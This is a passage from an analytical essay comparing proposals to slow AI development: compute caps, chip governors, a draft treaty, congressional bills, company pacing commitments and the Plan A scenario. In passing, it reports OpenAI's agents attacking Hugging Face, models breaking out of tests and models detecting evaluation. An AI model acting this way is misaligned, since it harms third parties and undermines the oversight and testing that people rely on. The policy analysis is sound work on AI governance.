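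The two caps also limit how long a system can work alone. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including those that produced its earlier outputs, and stops counting only where a person has significantly changed the input. A system working alone at the speed cap would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in somewhat less than 116 days, because its training counts too.

This way of counting closes some loopholes. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training counts toward the small one's total. Copies of a model that work together would probably count as one system, since each copy's output depends on the others, while copies that serve separate customers would not. But Aguirre doesn't count trial models that people look at and discard. So the caps would not directly restrain experiments, which took most of OpenAI's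 research compute in 2024.

He suggests introducing the limits in four steps:

1. The US government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, developers must register every run above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. Anyone with a tightly connected cluster that can perform 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, must regularly get permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
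3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They restrict sales of the best chips to countries that stay out.
4. The chips report their use directly to the agency. It agrees on limits with the member countries, which give them legal force. It can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

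Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, explains how a governor could control chips remotely. Each chip holds a secret key that it uses to sign messages. The governor can license the chip to perform a fixed number of operations, after which it stops until a new license arrives. The chip can also block connections to chips outside an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster. To check where a chip is, the governor times its reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away.

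Aguirre thinks a compute limit would have to be very low to prevent AGI by itself, so a developer might need approval even below the caps. He defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A developer would have to register a system that was strong in two of these properties. If the system was strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorized level and build in an off switch that nobody could remove.

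When Aguirre proposed the 10^27 cap in March 2025, it was higher than the training compute of any existing model. If the forecast for Abilene is right, a single site could now exceed it fourfold. The cap would now interfere with developers' plans, so they have more reason to fight it than they did at first. Aguirre also concedes that as chips get faster, the rules will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and that people will object to the surveillance.

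### A ban with one exception

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a cap 1,000 times lower than Aguirre's. They worked at the campaign group Control AI and wrote the paper for governments about to attend the UK's AI Safety Summit.

Miotti and Wasil propose that only one organization in the world be allowed to develop AI using more than 10^24 FLOP. This organization, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would be a secure laboratory under international control. Companies could freely train smaller models up to a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti and Wasil give no number. Between that threshold and 10^24 FLOP, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that its model was acceptably safe.

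The middle tier might amount to a ban as well. Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company could, for example, show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, or that breaking the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But they admit that experts do not know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. Unless researchers found a way, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application.

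MAGIC would set the thresholds and change them as methods improved. If the upper threshold were too high, a company might build AGI outside MAGIC, and if it were too low, it would block harmless work. (*Taking control* has these two dangers the wrong way round.) Miotti and Wasil also want governments to be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency, and to practice doing so. In one drill, officials would get OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

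They hoped that one major country would adopt a cap first and that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty followed.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), provides the full text of a possible treaty. Like Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but it makes no exception for an international laboratory while the ban lasts. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would check that these runs used only permitted methods.

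Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took roughly 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the treaty, people could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. California's law does not apply until a training run reaches 100 times the treaty's upper limit.

The treaty would also require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the lower limit but would have great difficulty breaking the upper one.

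The big data centers would stay open to run existing models, which would make the inspectors' job much harder. Colossus 2 could exceed the upper limit in well under an hour, so inspectors would need to know at all times what its chips were doing.

Aguirre thinks the security features of today's chips are good enough for a first version of remote control. Scher and colleagues consider the technology immature and want inspectors to have physical access to the chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues' assumption is safer, because the owner of a chip in an unknown location could decline to install the software that reports its use.

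Countries would also forbid research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Otherwise, better algorithms would make the permitted models more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The proposal would exempt applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

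The United States and China would lead the coalition that ran the treaty. If a country broke the rules, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. The restrictions would remain until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One possible condition for lifting them is that alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years.

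Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might reveal secrets, authoritarian governments might abuse the powers the treaty created, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, so they suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty in stages.

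The treaty's ban is meant to begin before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. If it began later, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people ran existing models. People still chose the direction of Anthropic's research in May 2026, but Claude was already writing most of the company's code, so the treaty's focus on training may soon be out of date.

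### Controlling chips instead of research

Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips in place would let a country that abandoned the treaty move quickly. This is a reason to restrict the chips and leave research mostly alone.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends nearly the opposite, with the United States and China restraining algorithms while computing power keeps growing. In an online discussion of the scenario, someone who had worked on it described an alternative called "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building many data centers. Researchers could keep improving algorithms, but more slowly, because they would have less compute for experiments. The contributor thought that this alone could often provide 15 to 30 more years, but gave no calculation and did not say how many chips would be allowed,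 who would enforce the limit or when it would end.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, argues more fully for a similar policy. It suggests that governments ban the construction of new compute and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. It compares spare chips to dry tinder because, if an agreement collapsed, a developer with more chips could race to superintelligence much faster.

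Forethought sees two main drawbacks to limiting computing power. First, developers would have to get more capability out of smaller models, which might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. With plenty of compute, developers could instead use larger models that write their reasoning in words. Second, a secret project could copy a new algorithm more easily than a data center. Developers could reduce this problem by tightening security and choosing algorithms that work well only on very large clusters.

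Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but leans toward starting with a limit on chips because it would be easier to reverse. Governments could allow more data centers if the limit proved to be a mistake, but if they let chips accumulate and came to regret it, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy hugely valuable property. This is a good argument, though it assumes that the delay would do little harm.

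Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion wanted governments to destroy much of the existing supply chain, including many of the chips, the factories and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The participant estimated that if the agreement collapsed, rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if almost nobody else had any.

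### From a public statement to bills in Congress

The politicians who have taken up the cause ask for bans and pauses but do not set a maximum for training compute. They could draw on the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, according to a 2026 version of Scher and colleagues' paper. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

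Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont quoted the statement in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on March 25. The bill would forbid anyone in the United States to build or upgrade an AI data center. A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Judging by how much electricity OpenAI's chips used at the end of 2025, 20 megawatts would power about 18,000 H100-equivalents.

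The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

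The bill therefore serves two aims that might not be achieved together. Even if researchers solved alignment, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also dealt with electricity bills and union jobs. Construction could resume at full speed once Congress met all the conditions, even though requiring federal approval before release would not necessarily stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use.

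The moratorium would freeze construction in the United States but not limit training, so a developer could still use Colossus 2 for a run of any size. To stop construction from moving abroad, Sanders would ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without similar laws. The ban's effect would depend on how far US officials could apply it to chips made in Taiwan that never pass through the United States.

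Sanders's second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, concerns AI systems rather than buildings. His office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In announcing it, Sanders referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's full text was not yet public and that its support in Congress was unclear.

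According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone who tried to evade the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

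The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most writers would call that AGI, and some people would say it already exists. Because the summary doesn't mention a FLOP threshold, a prosecutor might have to prove that a system had reached this level, which is much harder than establishing the size of a training run.

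| Proposal | What it restricts | Limit | Enforcer | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | Growth of the largest training run | 1.6 times a year, from 10^24 FLOP in 2022 | None | 2050 |
| Aguirre | Training, and the speed of running a model | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second | National regulators, later an international agency | When countries agree to raise the caps |
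| Miotti and Wasil | Training outside MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC and national regulators | When MAGIC raises the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | Training, chip clusters and research | 10^24 FLOP, and 16 H100s outside monitored sites | A coalition led by the United States and China | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Plan A* | Supply of chips | No number | Not specified | Not specified |
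| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No number | Not specified | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Data center moratorium bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers in the United States | 20 megawatts, or any size if the site serves AI "at scale" | Department of Energy | When Congress passes the required laws |
| Superintelligence ban bill | Superintelligence and, temporarily, advanced AI | No FLOP number in the summary | A new federal agency | Never for the ban; for the pause, when the agency has rules |

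### Local bans on data centers

A town or state can also try to keep data centers out. Local opponents often worry about electricity bills, water and pollution rather than dangerous AI, and Sanders's moratorium bill covers many of the same concerns. The bill would require the Department of Energy to report quarterly on each site's energy and water use, emissions and noise.

Local opposition is therefore weak evidence that people want to slow AI. A company could satisfy many opponents by building a site that had its own clean power and used little water. Someone who wanted to slow AI would still object, because the site would be just as useful for training a dangerous model.

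The two groups can still work together for now, and their alliance crosses party lines. Axios reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had found common ground in opposing data centers.

A local ban on data centers does little to reduce the world's total compute, because it doesn't change how many chips the factories make. The owner can send the chips to another town, state or country. Even if a rejected one-gigawatt project were never built anywhere, the loss would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of what the world would add in 2026 if chip sales grew 2.5-fold.

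Many refusals together could matter more. Several million chips were probably waiting for installation at the end of 2025, and if developers kept losing sites, more chips would sit idle for longer. This would slow the growth of computing power in use, but not of the total stock of chips. The idle chips could all start running soon after their owners found somewhere to install them.

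## Slowing development by agreement while computing power keeps growing

Most of the company leaders who want AI to advance more slowly favor pacing development, which means slowing it deliberately, by agreement or law, without stopping it. They have not asked anyone to limit chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear, in one country or worldwide. Such a rule governs what a company trains or how it uses a model, and leaves the company free to keep adding computing power. That would suit Anthropic, which has huge compute contracts it cannot easily cancel.

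Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing AI to a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

### A scheme from 2023

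The idea that developers should slow down together is at least three years old. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described a scheme in which one dangerous model would halt similar work across the industry:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
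3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get competing companies to stop work together. Public pressure might be enough, the companies might sign an agreement, a single auditor might test several companies' models and alert them all, or a law might require the scheme. The first three depend on the companies' consent, and Alaga and Schuett worried that competitors who agreed to stop work might break antitrust law.

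They did not say what test result would count as a failure, or how similar two models had to be for development of both to stop. The 2026 proposals have similar gaps, but some would slow every major new model, whether or not a test had found a problem with it.

### The July letter

Employees of frontier developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

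The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they did not say what the tools were, how fast would be too fast, or who would decide. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

The signatories included many of the companies' most senior people, among them Amodei and Pachocki. Andrew Trask counted the names that evening and, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

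In the prisoner's dilemma in that title, two companies would both rather slow down together than race. But each does better by going fast, whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't, so both race. An agreement can change this only if each company can check that the other is keeping to it, which is why the signatories asked for the tools first.

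The reasoning assumes that a company gains by winning even a dangerous race. If its leaders thought their own speed substantially raised the chance of killing everyone, they would have a reason to slow down even if their competitors did not.

Nate Soares, who had compared AI to an unsafe bridge, thought the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* prints his objections clause by clause, with replies:

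- Soares disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. Mowshowitz found this too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".
- Soares suspected that "address emerging risks" had two meanings. The public would think of models that sometimes break out of a test, while the signatories would think of machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose, and thought this was the right choice.
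- Soares doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could restrain a superintelligence that was improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that they help somewhat, and that the letter does not imply they would be enough.
- Soares called "pace" a weasel word. Mowshowitz considered it one of the letter's best choices.

Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought many people would not have signed the letter if it had included the word "stop".

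He was probably right about the signatures. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). But for all these people to sign it, the letter had to leave open how much slowing they wanted, so a government could not learn that from it. By November, the main dispute was over how much to slow development.

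### September's appeals and the White House accord

On September 3, the five state legislators who were the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to act immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They wrote that the companies should cooperate in this way until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

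The employees had appealed to the government because no company could slow down alone. The legislators instead appealed to the companies, since they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They stressed that the framework would not replace new laws, but without a law, a company could leave the framework whenever it liked.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

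He also thought the need had become urgent. AI's growing ability to help build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's had been in July, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

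For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, each harder to reach than the one before. ABC News reports that the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Next, countries could agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. A full pause would be the hardest, and Amodei does not recommend one.

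Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argued that two countries that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little strategic advantage and might become much safer. The comparison is weak because inspectors can count missiles but cannot directly measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor. Chips are much easier to count, so the analogy supports a limit on computing power at least as well as the speed limit he wants.

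Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Amodei's most basic proposal was a ban on AI bioweapons, and on September 23 he asked the United Nations Security Council to support it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

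The first joint commitment after these appeals was the White House accord of September 29. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company first sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A board committee then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not limit how fast a company that passes these checks can train its next model.

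The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that laws might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks, who was again advising Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### The proposals of November 30

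Amodei published a sequel two months later. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He proposes a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
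2. Government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test the models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

The first element would cover models that companies keep for their own research, which are mostly outside the EU's rules. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

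The most original part is the speed limit, a waiting period set by law. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company had a significantly more capable model, it could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, which doesn't alarm him. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build the next, without any person taking part or understanding the process. He wants the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

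People would have those months to study a model before it influenced the next one. However, somebody would have to decide which research counted as improving capabilities, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions better can make it safer and more useful. Developers can also improve a model in many small steps, none of which looks significant alone. Embedded evaluators could watch for this, but they would need a clear rule to apply.

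Amodei would still have the United States keep its controls on chip exports to China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backs three bills in Congress on this subject. Under his plan, American computing power could keep growing while China's grew more slowly.

He would let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of tort liability. But he describes liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, which is the negligence standard, while Weil wants strict liability.

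OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the world must keep building smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

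They propose that the limits loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. They also propose that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the memo, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

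Downes is too dismissive of the principle, because a company that accepted it would be agreeing that some systems are too capable to build. His doubt about the measure is more reasonable. A perplexity score does not directly measure whether a model can deceive its developers or run a laboratory. Someone would still have to decide what score was too good, and the limit could loosen whenever developers became more confident in their own safeguards.

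### What the companies have done so far

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The voluntary measures are more substantial, but they are much weaker than the requests.

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | Amodei | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some voluntarily |
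| Outside audits of safety controls | White House accord | Companies are to hire auditors by December 31 |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei | Anthropic will try a 14-day wait |
| Government power to block training and releases | Amodei | A proposal for Congress |
| A framework that the companies negotiate and outsiders verify | Five state legislators | The companies have agreed to meet about safety standards |
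| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Altman and Brockman | A proposal to other developers |

The US government had already held up some releases. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Nolan describes this as a period with few rules and little transparency. These interventions delayed public access to the models, which is different from slowing research on the next ones.

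Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The start moved from November to January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

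As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is a much milder version of Jeremy Howard's rule for the company with the best model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about Amodei's second essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. After the second, he revised the 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

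The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the company's staff would continue their research during the wait, with the previous model to help them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait that stayed in force throughout would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

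By the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic can keep finding better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run begins.

These are all median estimates with wide uncertainty, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. Even so, they help explain why Amodei and his critics see the same delay so differently. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly slowing the industry. That is a good reason to prefer a rule that applies to every company over relying on one company's restraint.

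Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that leading the field strengthens this effect but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

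Lifland welcomes the waiting periods, partly as practice, and supports most of Amodei's bill, but he disagrees about how the government should decide when to slow development. Amodei would block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities, while Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland's approach would be easier to enforce because officials can measure compute, whereas experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe enough.

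Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long the slowdown must last. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that the United States could do this largely by itself. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, longer than America's lead over China would allow, so he wants the government to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal.

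### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had already described such a deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his five co-authors recommend a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Unlike Amodei, they would put nearly all of the world's AI chips under international supervision, but their plan would let the number of chips keep growing, which the draft treaty would not.

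*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal would work between two governments that don't trust each other:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Large data centers are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest, though the authors expect each side to miss a small share.
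3. They put the chips in licensed data centers that both countries can audit. Monitoring equipment, which might take one or two years to develop, shows each government what the other's chips are doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable an AI may be, and raise it at the same time and the same rate in both countries.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, which people everywhere could use. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for data centers and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s, the two governments would hold the ceiling on AI ability at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would use AIs at that level to work on alignment, and would not allow superintelligence until they were confident it would be safe.

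Research would be far more open than it is now. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. This would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous project. It would also help anyone with unmonitored chips, since they could read about each new method.

The scenario projects that computing power will grow enormously during the slowdown. In it, every citizen receives a payment whose value depends on compute production. The payment rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, a 64-fold increase. AIs below the ceiling would be doing most white-collar work by then, and the extra chips would let many more of them run at once.

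*Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to go more slowly than safety requires. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long delay would also give a secret project time to catch up, and would leave the world without AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

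These are good reasons to use the time while a deal lasts, but they do not show that the stock of chips has to grow. If agreements tend to break down, Forethought's warning about dry tinder becomes more serious, because each country would leave a failed deal with far more computing power than it had when it signed. The case for more chips depends on the wealth they would produce and on the number of AIs that could work on alignment.

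The ceiling would also be harder to check than the chips. Auditors could see that a data center was training a model, but they would need reliable tests to know how capable it was, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. A cap measured in FLOP would avoid this problem, but it would not account for improvements in algorithms.

The authors do not expect the deal to last forever. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so a model that needs a city-sized data center today may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Inspectors could then no longer find everyone able to train a dangerous AI.

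## Whether limits on chips work while algorithms improve

A limit on chips or training runs restricts only one source of progress. Developers also find better algorithms and training data, so each year they need less compute to train a model of a given ability. A limit would delay progress by only a few years if these improvements would continue at full speed without more chips, but it could delay progress by decades if they depend on chips.

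### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The term usually covers better data as well as better algorithms.

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If governments then froze physical compute, effective compute would still triple each year. Each tenfold increase in compute has tended to raise capabilities by about the same amount, so the pace of progress roughly follows the logarithm of compute growth. Log 3 divided by log 12 is 0.44, so progress would continue at 44% of its former pace.

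Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress if physical compute froze |
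| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 10× | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 71% |

On Ho's best guess, a freeze would stretch four years of progress to just under seven.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because the data are poor. A common method is to track the least compute any model needed each year to reach a fixed level of ability. Developers often don't disclose their compute, so each trend line is based on only a few models. An influential 2024 estimate was threefold a year, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 64. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). MIRI, whose staff drafted the treaty, gives an estimate at the fast end in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average, and the median in the same data is 16.

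These "catch-up" figures measure how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved, which is easier than going beyond it. For example, a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early case, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. If nobody could train larger models, developers would run out of better ones to copy.

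### Whether algorithms improve without more chips

The table is based on the assumption that freezing chips would leave algorithmic progress unchanged. That is unlikely, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and researchers need chips to find out which methods work.

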